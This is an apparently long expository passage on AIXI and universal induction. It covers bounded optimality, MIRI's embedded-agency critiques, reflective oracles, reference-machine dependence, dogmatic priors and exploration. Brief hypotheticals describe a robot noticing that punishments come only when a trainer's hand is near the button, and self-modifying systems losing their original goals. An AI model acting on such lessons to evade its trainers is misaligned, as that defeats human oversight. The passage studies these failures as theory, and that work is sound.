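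The difficulty lies in what "closer" means. Suppose a machine has time to test about a million programs before each prediction. The obvious way to imitate Solomonoff induction is to test the shortest programs first, which covers every program of up to 19 bits. Now suppose the source repeats a 20-bit pattern forever, and its shortest program takes 40 bits, half for the instruction to repeat and half for the pattern. None of the programs the machine tests will fit. A narrow learner that considers only repeating 20-bit patterns has about a million candidates, so it can test them all and find the right one. Testing every program of up to 40 bits would take the imitation about two million times as much computation.

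An agent can resemble AIXI more closely in its method and still perform worse. When an ideal ignores a constraint, the best option under that constraint may look nothing like the ideal. AIXI would use any amount of computation to raise its expected reward by a trillionth, and it never forgets anything, but a real machine that copied either behavior would be useless.

A careful defender will say that the target was always AIXI's score, rather than its method. We can keep Legg and Hutter's measure and ask which program, among those that run on a given computer in the time allowed, scores highest. In the 1990s, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian called the best program for a given machine "bounded optimal". Hutter's time-bounded versions of AIXI belong to the same line of thought. Under this measure, the narrow learner wins where repeating patterns are common and loses elsewhere, and its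 score adds up the results. Deciding what to remember and when to stop thinking also raises the score, if the environments keep changing while the agent computes. I think this reply answers the charge that AIXI's goal is no use to limited agents.

 It does change which part of the measure matters most.

For an agent without limits, the weights given to environments often matter little, at least for prediction, because enough data will outweigh them. An agent with limited memory has to give up one skill to gain another, so the weights determine which skills it gets. Suppose it has room for only one of two skills. The first adds 0.2 to its reward in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe, and the second adds 1 in an environment that takes 20 bits. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the first skill adds $0.2 \times 2^{-10}$ to the agent's score and the second adds $2^{-20}$, so the first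 counts for about 205 times as much. If we live in the second environment, the agent with the second skill would be the better one to build, even though it scores lower.

Chollet avoids this by limiting the scope to human tasks, and CompressARC does so by using a network built for coloured grids. Both choices put knowledge about our world into the target. A defender of AIXI can do the same by changing AIXI's weights, but then the target no longer follows from simplicity alone.

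## The view that AIXI is a useful ideal that leaves out parts of agency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the safety of advanced AI, think a theory of agents should begin by assuming unlimited computation, as AIXI does. They criticize AIXI because they think it would still go wrong in certain situations, however fast its computer was.

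### Why start with unlimited computation?

Yudkowsky and Soares often use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" then touring America, must have a person inside. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He thought each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while chess moves do not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by minimax. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997, but Shannon had already answered Poe's objection. A faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he didn't know what it should compute.

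Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if we can't say how to solve a problem with infinite computing power, we don't yet understand the problem. AIXI uses infinite computing power to solve one problem, which is how to collect reward in an unknown world from a position outside it. Yudkowsky has compared AIXI to the perfect rolling ball of a physics textbook, which is unrealistic but has to be understood before a student moves on to real balls.

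In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, much as AIXI acts on its environment from outside, while Emmy is part of the world she acts in. They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" because such agents are made of different stuff from their world. They write that "we really understand how Alexei works" and that they want to understand Emmy in the same way.

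Failing the test shows that we are missing something, but an agent can pass it by assuming a difficulty away. AIXI, for example, has unlimited computation, so it never has to choose which calculation to do first. Wang objected to AIXI for this reason.

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works with Hutter, has replied to these criticisms one by one. He first presented his replies as rebuttals of nearly every criticism, but later called that a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly right but too informal to show exactly where AIXI fails.

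### The anvil problem

AIXI's programs take the agent's actions as inputs, so they can predict an action's consequences but can't determine which action the agent takes. The formula also assumes that the agent will pick the best action in every later cycle. Suppose a good approximation of AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot that it controls. It could learn a great deal about anvils and that computer, but none of its hypotheses predicts that it will stop choosing actions if the computer breaks. It might therefore drop an anvil on the computer to see what happens. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces the failure to the lack of a self-model.

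Punishing the robot whenever it approaches a danger might not prevent this. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic called Rob, who speaks for the author and Yudkowsky, and an invented defender called Xia, Rob argues that the robot would learn only what its trainers consider dangerous. A small punishment near a cliff also doesn't rule out a large reward at the bottom, so an agent that values information might jump to find out. The robot might also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button.

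Xia then proposes adding hypotheses in which the observations stop. Rob objects that a program with a special rule for stopping is longer than one that simply continues, so AIXI would never expect to stop. This overlooks that AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that at some point print nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In each cycle the agent can choose a reward of 1, or a reward of 2 with a 50% chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing 1 has an expected value of 1 and always choosing 2 has an expected value of 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe reward without any concept of its own hardware.

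But this caution weakens as the agent survives. A hypothesis that predicts an even chance of ending in every cycle loses half its weight, relative to one that predicts no danger, each time the agent survives a cycle. After ten cycles, it has 1/1,024 of its original relative weight. Only dangers the agent has not yet tried can stay probable. The caution also depends on the rewards. The standard calculation counts the end as zero reward forever, so an agent whose other rewards are all negative would seek it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the probability missing from these programs matches a real risk of death, and they consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance.

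Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a clearer failure, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation can flip bits in its computer. Suppose that carrying a tool through a radioactive room earns 10, dropping it there earns 0, and a safer job earns 4. The robot tries the room ten times. It decides to carry the tool every time, but on nine occasions the radiation changes the decision and the robot drops it. (The numbers are invented.)

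AIXI's history then records that it dropped nine times, earning 0, and carried once, earning 10. It correctly learns that carrying earns a reward of 10, plans to carry next time, and goes back in. It never learns that it can't rely on its own plan, because it chooses its actions rather than predicting them.

Wyeth and Hutter repair this by having the agent recalculate what it would have done at each point in the past. A "hardened" AIXI finds that it would have chosen to carry the tool all ten times but earned 10 only once. It attributes the difference to the world, expects about 1 from the room, and takes the safer job. If its engineers had first interfered with its computer in harmless ways, it could also infer that an anvil would interfere permanently. It would then avoid the anvil for the right practical reason, although it still could not represent its choices as produced by the computer.

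Hutter has long insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil anyway, because people believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. The comparison therefore supports giving a robot warning signals and careful training, but it does not show that AIXI's formula is enough.

### Agents that can read the program

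Soares also asks how AIXI would bargain with someone who can read its program. A program that visibly commits to keeping a promise may get a better deal than one that doesn't. AIXI can't take this into account, because in all its hypotheses it affects the world only through its actions.

Even computing can have effects. Wyeth recounts Soares's "Heating Up" game, in which a box lets each agent take one prize. An agent could crack the box open and take all ten, but only after an enormous calculation, and a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Soares argues that AIXI would not see the danger because it doesn't know that its thinking happens in hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn from experience which computations produce heat. He considers the game unfair to an approximation that doesn't control its computations.

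On code reading, Wyeth replies that AIXI has no code, since no program computes it, and that the owners of an approximation can keep its code secret. Most people would do no better than AIXI if a doctor agreed to treat only patients whose brain scans showed a particular pattern. He adds that someone reading a program usually has to run it to find out what it does. An agent that can't tell whether it is the original or the test run has a reason to choose well for both. This last reply works only if the agent in the test run gives weight to how the original fares. AIXI maximizes the rewards in its own history, so it has no such reason.

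Keeping its choice secret also doesn't help an agent that faces a copy of itself. Suppose two agents must each cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. AIXI treats its own choice as an input from outside, so it learns nothing from that choice about what the other agent will do. If it thinks the other is equally likely to do either, it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and it expects more from defecting at every other probability too. Two copies of AIXI would therefore defect and get 1 each, although each could have known that the other would make the same choice.

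The same assumption helped AIXI in the barometer example, but when an agent faces a copy of itself, its choice is evidence of what the copy will choose, and AIXI doesn't use that evidence. Wyeth thinks situations with exposed code almost never occur in practice. Situations with copies are less unusual, since companies already run many agents on the same model.

### Facts that follow but that nobody has calculated

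A short program can print the digits of π. Anyone who knows the program probably has the shortest description of the sequence they will ever find, but they still don't know a digit that nobody has calculated. A probability of 1/10 seems right for that digit being a 7. But the usual rules of probability assign probability 1 to every logical consequence of a certainty, so a reasoner who is certain of the program should be certain of the digit. Uncertainty about what follows from one's own knowledge is called logical uncertainty, and AIXI has none, because in the model all calculations are finished.

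In 2016 Garrabrant and several colleagues at MIRI proposed logical induction, a method for reasoners that have not finished their calculations. It works like a market in mathematical statements. A share in "this digit is a 7" pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader using a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept pricing such shares at 0.20 for new digits, a trader who sold them all would pay out on about one in ten and gain 0.10 per share on average. The price therefore has to approach 0.10, unless some fast strategy can predict the digits better.

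Logical induction is computable, but far too slow to use. Wyeth observes that the best proposals for handling logical uncertainty beat every polynomial-time (roughly, fast) heuristic but take exponential time.

Wyeth has changed his mind about this gap more than about any other. At first he granted that Solomonoff induction is probably a poor model of limited reasoners, but expected AIXI to help as the limit they approach. He also imagined an inner AIXI that would choose what an outer, limited reasoner should think about. By July 2025 he had given this up, partly because of an argument by Demski. An agent with AIXI's powers would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, so we can't learn from its behaviour how to use one well. Wyeth still hopes that studying approximations of AIXI will help.

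### Changes to the agent itself

A real AI system might rewrite its own program. AIXI can't consider this, because its formula assumes that the same formula will choose every later action. Soares points out that connecting AIXI's output to its own program doesn't solve the problem. The agent would be AIXI for one step, and after that it would be whatever program it had written, so AIXI's theorems would no longer apply. The new program might not even have a model of its environment.

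Wyeth concedes that the original model doesn't cover self-improvement. He regards this as a limit on its scope, since an agent that is already optimal has nothing to improve. This is a fair defence of AIXI as a definition of the best possible agent, but it means that AIXI can't help with the case that worries MIRI, in which a moderately intelligent system makes itself more capable and may not keep its original goals.

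Hardening doesn't carry over easily to judging upgrades. A hardened agent recognises damage by comparing what it did with what it calculates it should have done. To judge an upgrade this way, it would have to calculate what a more capable version of itself would do, and if it could do that, it would hardly need the upgrade.

### Why AIXI cannot simply add itself to its hypotheses

An obvious repair is to let the programs predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this agent, which they call joint AIXI. But AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. When those hypotheses must also predict AIXI's own actions, the true history may come from a source that isn't among them, and Solomonoff's error bound no longer applies.

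Wyeth and Hutter show that the joint predictor can fail even in a very simple environment, where the reward just repeats the action. For at least one sequence of actions, it never permanently assigns a high probability to the next reward matching the action just taken. No program can produce that sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. They also prove that the predictor learns every deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to one. These results leave open whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice.

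The same problem arises when two AIXI agents meet. Their predictions converge only if the true environment has some weight in the mixture, a condition called a "grain of truth". Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses changes what the second agent does, so the first agent's hypotheses need updating, which changes the first agent, and so on without end. The set of hypotheses therefore has to include, from the start, the agents that use it.

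Reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2015, make such a list possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Is the probability that this machine prints 1 greater than one half?", even when the machine can consult the same oracle. A machine could be programmed to ask this question about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, which would make a fixed answer of yes or no false. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the number in the question. For this machine, it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, as the rule requires.

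*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used these oracles to build a class of environments that includes other agents reasoning about the same class. It also proved that if agents in this class all use Thompson sampling, they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

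Some reflective oracles are also easier to approximate than the original AIXI. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But they can't say how it would treat self-improvement, because it still has unlimited computation.

### What the 2025 framework changes

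*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which has Hutter among its authors, goes further and removes the division between agent and environment from the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is now a "universe", a single program that prints the agent's actions along with its observations and rewards. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the next action and $e$ the observation and reward that follow. The agent predicts with the mixture $\rho$:

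$$\rho(e \mid h a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h a)\,\lambda(e \mid h a), \qquad w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a universe and $w$ is its current weight. The new equation, on the right, increases the weight of universes in which the agent was likely to take the action it is considering. In AIXI, only observations and rewards can change the weights.

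In the game with a possible copy, suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to universes where the other agent runs the same program and 0.4 to universes where the other is unrelated and equally likely to cooperate or defect. Suppose it also considers its own two actions equally likely in all these universes, so that neither choice changes the weights. If it cooperates, it expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which gives an expected reward of 2.4. If it defects, that probability is only 0.2 and the expected reward is 1.8, so it cooperates.

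Because the universal prior favors short programs, it makes copies of an agent plausible even before there is any evidence. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. A copy therefore gets about $2^{1000}$ times the prior weight of any particular unrelated partner. There are roughly that many possible partners of this size, so the agent can't assume that the other is a copy, but that possibility starts with a substantial share of the total weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the universal prior links agents with their environments in this way for any choice of universal Turing machine.

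The framework can use reflective oracles, but it also introduces an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal mixture over machines that may query an oracle for that same mixture's predictions. This definition is circular because the mixture and the machines depend on each other, but the central theorem proves that a consistent solution exists. An agent that consults the inductor doesn't have to work through "I predict that you predict that I predict", because the solution already accounts for every level.

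Further theorems show that universes containing such agents are among the hypotheses, so the agents' predictions converge on the truth as they gain experience. Agents that look further ahead and calculate more precisely over time also settle into a kind of equilibrium, in which each does nearly the best it can given its beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. An agent can even come to believe that changing its behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

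Looking only a fixed number of steps ahead is not always enough. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that chooses its next action by predicting its own later behaviour instead of planning it. They conjectured that it would come to act like AIXI for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, but the 2025 work disproves this.

In Wyeth's example of how such agents go wrong, someone could easily swim to a better island but doubts that they would really swim after jumping in. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1, drowning is worth 0 and they think they would swim with probability 0.4, they stay and never find out that they would have swum. (The values are invented.) An agent that plans all its later actions would jump, but it would also keep returning to the radioactive room. Wyeth offered a proof that an agent of this kind would act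 almost optimally if it trusted itself enough, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

The framework has limitations. Neither oracle can exist on a real computer, and all the agents have to share one, so they agree about each other in a way that real strangers would not. With the new inductor, they must also share a prior, and they may ask only a limited number of questions before each action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists safe self-modification as an open problem.

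Treating actions as evidence can also mislead. If the same cause made the agent push the barometer's needle and brought storms, the agent would treat the storm as a reason not to push, even though leaving the needle alone would not prevent it. AIXI would not make that mistake. The authors reply that an embedded agent's choice is part of the universe and that ignoring the evidence it provides makes predictions worse. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, and the new theorems do not prove which agent chooses better.

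### An incomplete agent or too simple an idea of insight?

Most of these gaps are faults in the agent. The hardened AIXI, reflective AIXI and the 2025 agents all still predict with a mixture of programs that favours short ones. The repairs change what the programs describe, which machines they run on, and how the agent uses its predictions. In the game with a copy, the agent gains a kind of insight that AIXI lacked, because it understands another agent by noticing that one description covers them both. This is compression in Hutter's sense. Self-modification remains unsolved, but nothing so far suggests that solving it would need a different account of understanding.

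Rob's deepest objection in *The Problem with AIXI* is harder to answer this way. AIXI treats its experiences as the output of a program, but it can't form hypotheses about how those experiences relate to physical events in the world the program describes. Rob wants an agent that has these hypotheses, which he calls bridge hypotheses. It could then see someone else's brain injury and infer that the same injury would affect its own mind. The 2025 universes include the agent, so they can represent such an injury and its effect on the agent's actions. But each universe still prints one agent's history, and its weight in the mixture still depends on that history and on the program's length. The relation between the agent and its body is somewhere inside the program, as gravity is, so the earlier complaint that AIXI's programs have no labelled parts applies here too.

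Logical uncertainty is the one gap that counts directly against the account of insight. As with the dominoes on the chessboard, two people may give the same probability to every hypothesis about the world while only one of them sees what follows. A definition that measures insight by the probability given to short programs rates them equally. The repairs don't help, because the ideal agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has no use for explicit reasoning either. The paper points out that reasoning brings no new observations and only helps an imperfect predictor get closer to the ideal. But for any mind that isn't ideal, much of what we call insight is that kind of progress.

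## Whether simplicity can be measured without choosing a language

Agents in the 2025 framework still predict with a prior that favours short programs, as AIXI does. But a program's length depends on which universal Turing machine's language it is written in, and Hutter's definition of AIXI works with any of the infinitely many such machines.

### The same ten symbols on another machine

In the earlier example, two rules fitted the symbols 0101010101. The straight rule, "repeat 01", took 10 bits, and the bent rule, "repeat 01 five times, then print 1 forever", took 16. A second universal machine, $V$, runs every program as $U$ does, but flips the eleventh symbol and every later odd-numbered symbol before printing the output. On $V$, the 10-bit program prints 0101010101 and then only 1s, because the flips turn every later 0 into a 1. The 16-bit program, whose later symbols were all 1s, now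 prints 010101… forever.

| | Machine $U$ | Machine $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the straight rule | 10 bits | 16 bits |
| Length of the bent rule | 16 bits | 10 bits |
| Probability that the next symbol is 0 | 64/65 | 1/65 |

Both rules still fit the data perfectly, so the odds after ten symbols again equal the prior odds, which are now 64 to 1 in favour of the bent rule. An agent that uses $V$ will guess 1.

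$V$'s description mentions the eleventh symbol because it takes $U$ as the starting point, so this doesn't make $V$ the more complicated machine. Flipping a symbol twice restores it, so someone who started with $V$ would describe $U$ as the machine that runs programs normally and then flips the eleventh symbol, the thirteenth and so on. Each machine is the other plus the same set of flips, and both can run any program.

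Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" has the same structure. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) compares the hypothesis that all emeralds are green with the hypothesis that emeralds found until 2020 are green and later ones are blue. Both fitted every emerald known at the time, and the first seems simpler. But let "grue" mean green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and let "bleen" mean the reverse. The second hypothesis then has the shorter statement, "all emeralds are grue", while the first becomes "all emeralds are grue until 2020 and bleen afterwards". Emeralds found since 2020 are still green, but the puzzle works equally well with a later date.

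Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to universal machines and calls those like $V$ "gruesome". A Python program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and a second loop. The difference reflects which operations Python's designers chose to build in. Neth argues that Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to expect another zero after a row of zeros unless there is a principled reason to prefer the natural machine. Someone also has to decide how to turn the world into a string of bits, and there are many ways to encode, say, the state of the stock market.

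### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Defenders usually answer with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV} \quad \text{for every string } x$$

The proof is that $U$ can run any program written for $V$ if we put a translator in front of the program, and the translator's length doesn't depend on $x$. In the example, the translator only has to specify which symbols to flip. Hutter therefore describes $K$ as "nearly independent" of the machine.

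The constant also limits how much a poor choice of machine can worsen predictions. If the true source takes $c$ more bits on one machine than on another, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by about $0.35c$. For a deterministic sequence, the bound on the number of wrong guesses rises by about $c$.

Neth also explains a stronger result, based on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If one universal prior gives an event positive probability, so does every other. The largest disagreement between two universal priors about any future event therefore shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data. This holds "almost surely", meaning that the exceptions have a total probability of zero.

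These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because the constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the complexities per symbol that they assign to it converge, because the constant is divided by a growing number of symbols. But if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount. For example, a random string of a million bits has no short program on $U$, but we can design a universal machine that prints it from a few bits. An agent's history is always finite, so the second case is the one that matters in practice.

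*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) interprets the theorem as a guarantee that evidence overrides the choice of language after a finite number of steps, and then adds an "adversarial corollary" against general learning. An adversary who knows how long a learner will run can always exploit this guarantee by choosing a machine whose oddities appear just before the end. For example, if $V$'s first flip came at symbol 1,000,001 instead of symbol 11, its predictor would predict the alternating sequence correctly a million times and then be confidently wrong.

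For any two universal predictors, Sterkenburg notes, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge. No program can produce these sequences, because both predictors converge on the truth on any sequence a program produces. The disagreement therefore matters only if the world isn't computable.

Hutter also showed that, on computable sequences, the probability the predictor gives to the wrong symbol at step $t$ cannot fall below roughly $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest description of $t$. Step 1,048,576 has a short description, $2^{20}$, so the predictor stays less certain there than at most neighbouring steps. The choice of machine determines which numbers have short descriptions, and therefore at which steps the predictor is less certain.

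*Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts the dependence on the machine and proposes that the theory's predictions are only those that hold on every universal machine. After a growing run of 1s, for example, the probability of another 1 approaches 1 whichever machine we use. This makes the theory objective, but it then predicts nothing about the eleventh symbol after 0101010101, because $U$ and $V$ give different predictions there. The same is true after any other fixed number of symbols, because we can always build a machine that predicts a break in the pattern at the next symbol.

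### Why the choice matters more for an agent that acts

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data will eventually correct a bad choice of machine. An agent chooses which data it gets. If it wrongly believes that an action is disastrous, it won't take that action or discover its mistake. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this difference to show that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and discount later rewards, so that the value of any policy also lies between 0 and 1. They construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly, even though each prior gives some weight to every computable environment.

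Their "indifference prior" is for an agent that lives for $m$ steps. If the agent has two possible actions at each step, the machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as switches, one for each step. When a switch is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program. In Legg's example of two doors, one of which leads to reward, every program that puts the reward behind the left door has an equally long counterpart, with the opposite switch, that puts it behind the right door. Both doors therefore have the same expected reward. Each step has its own switch, so experience with earlier steps doesn't help, and every policy is optimal for this prior.

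Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime, because the result would no longer hold if the agent lived longer.

The "dogmatic prior" is harder to dismiss. Take any policy $\pi$ that a program can compute, however foolish. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. As soon as the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". The new prior is

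$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior is still universal because $\xi$ contains every computable environment. The proof that AIXI will now follow $\pi$ has three steps:

1. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight between them. Their shares stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.
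2. If the agent continues with $\pi$, both components predict the same future, so its expected value is whatever $\xi$ predicts for $\pi$.
3. If the agent departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ contributes nothing. Even if $\xi$ predicted the highest possible reward, the expected value would be at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

AIXI therefore stays with $\pi$ as long as $\pi$'s expected reward under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any departure is worth at most 0.091, so the agent keeps following a policy worth 0.2 even if another policy has an expected reward of 0.9 under the ordinary mixture. A single departure that led to any reward would prove $\nu$ false, but the agent never departs from $\pi$.

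In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent has to guess the bits of a sequence, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ earns 1/3 per guess, less than it would by tossing a coin. It would predict well if it cared only about the next reward, because a punishment that starts later would not deter it. Looking further ahead gave the agent a reason to try the second option in the example of two options with unknown costs, but under a dogmatic prior it has the opposite effect, because it makes the imagined punishment longer.

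A machine can have this effect while differing very little from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic machine needs at most about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits to run an ordinary program. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 10 bits, which would raise the limit on a predictor's wrong guesses by only about ten, but an agent that acts could follow a bad policy for its whole life.

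### Consequences for the measure of intelligence

Legg–Hutter intelligence is expected reward under a universal prior, so it also depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that if we fix this measure and give AIXI a different prior, one that is dogmatic about a policy $\pi$ that earns almost as little as possible, AIXI scores almost as low as any agent can.

We can also keep AIXI and change the measure so that AIXI scores badly. We find out which action AIXI takes first, then give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where that action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. By choosing another prior, we can also bring the score of a policy that does nothing as close as we like to the highest score.

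A table of stored answers can also score highly, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. If the table lists what AIXI would do over a long enough period, it scores almost as well as AIXI. Such tables exist, although no general procedure can produce them. This supports Chollet and Bennett's complaint that the measure gives full credit for stored answers.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof holds for every universal machine, so the result seemed safe from the choice of machine. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

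No policy can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, so every policy is Pareto optimal. If policy $B$ does better than policy $A$ in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for $A$, which replays that history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $A$'s action and 0 forever if it doesn't. $B$ therefore does worse there than $A$. The environment only has to store a finite history and one action, so it is computable even if $A$ isn't. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore rejects Pareto optimality as a useful standard for general agents.

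Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of universal machine. Their theorems refute the idea that any universal machine will do for AIXI, though this is nearly true for prediction. The theorems don't show that AIXI would behave badly with a sensible machine, or that most machines are bad.

### Failure to explore, and its remedies

Choosing a better reference machine would not solve every problem. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal, contrary to Hutter's conjecture, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. AIXI can remain suboptimal because it eventually stops exploring.

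For example, suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step at its usual job. A locked door may open at some unknown step, and anyone who goes through it afterwards earns 1 per step. The agent earns nothing on a step it spends trying the door. If it looks about 100 steps ahead, going through an open door is worth about 50 more than staying at the job, so trying the door is worthwhile as long as the probability that it has opened is above roughly 1 per cent.

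Each failed try rules out all the opening times up to that point. The probabilities of the possible opening times can't add up to more than 1, so the total for the remaining times eventually becomes tiny compared with the probability that the door never opens. After that the agent never tries again. If the door opens later, the agent keeps working for half of what it could earn, even though the environment is easy to compute. A different prior would change when the last try happens, but there would still be a last try.

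An agent of this type does learn to act optimally in some simpler worlds, provided that it can always get back to any situation and that it looks further and further ahead. In general, though, an agent that must eventually learn the best policy has to explore more than its own expected reward justifies.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds periods in which the agent chooses the actions it expects to be most informative. Averaged over time, its performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines the prior. But Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, probably very harmful or dangerous.

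Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while on one randomly drawn hypothesis, explores more purposefully. In the door example, the true opening time doesn't lose probability until the agent tries the door after that time, so the agent will eventually draw it or another time that makes a try worthwhile. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected gap between this agent and the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment the agent considers possible. The result holds for any prior that includes the true environment.

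They also studied regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knew the environment from the start. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, its average regret per step goes to zero. Otherwise no such guarantee is possible, because the agent may fall into a trap. The first guarantee is then almost worthless, since every action in an inescapable trap is equally bad and therefore counts as optimal. Even worse, Leike and colleagues write, an agent that satisfies the first guarantee has to explore every trap, because each might hide a treasure.

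More exploration can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, one lever gives a reward of slightly less than 1, one of $n$ other levers gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. The agent doesn't know which of the $n$ levers gives 1. Suppose there are 1,000 other levers, the first lever gives 0.999, and the agent has 1,000 pulls. An agent using AIXI's method stays with the first lever and loses 1 in total compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

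The two methods can be combined by making AIXI's mixture one of the hypotheses. If the mixture gets nearly all the weight, a Thompson sampler acts like AIXI most of the time and scores almost as well on Legg and Hutter's measure. The sampler still explores now and then, but how long it takes to find a better policy again depends on the weights. With these remedies, the long-run guarantee no longer depends on the choice of machine, but performance by any given date still does.

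### Whether simplicity does any work

Defenders of the universal prior usually credit its success to Ockham's razor. Sterkenburg argues that simplicity has nothing to do with the predictors' reliability. His argument uses a representation theorem, which shows that three recipes produce exactly the same set of universal predictors:

- run a universal machine on fair coin flips, as Solomonoff did;
- run one on a different random source, such as a biased coin;
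- average over all the hypotheses, with any computable weights that leave none of them out.

With a biased coin, shorter programs are not always more probable. If the coin shows 1 three-quarters of the time, the five-bit program 11111 comes up with probability 0.24 and the four-bit program 0000 with probability 0.004. But every predictor we can build with this coin can also be built with a fair coin and some other universal machine. Whether a predictor "favours short programs" therefore depends on how we describe it.

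What all these predictors share is dominance. For every hypothesis $\nu$ there is a positive constant $c_\nu$ such that

$$\xi(x) \ge c_\nu\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The mixture always assigns the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\nu$ assigns them. The proofs of the two error bounds rely only on this fact, so the predictor in the 0101 example still converged when we swapped the weights of the two programs.

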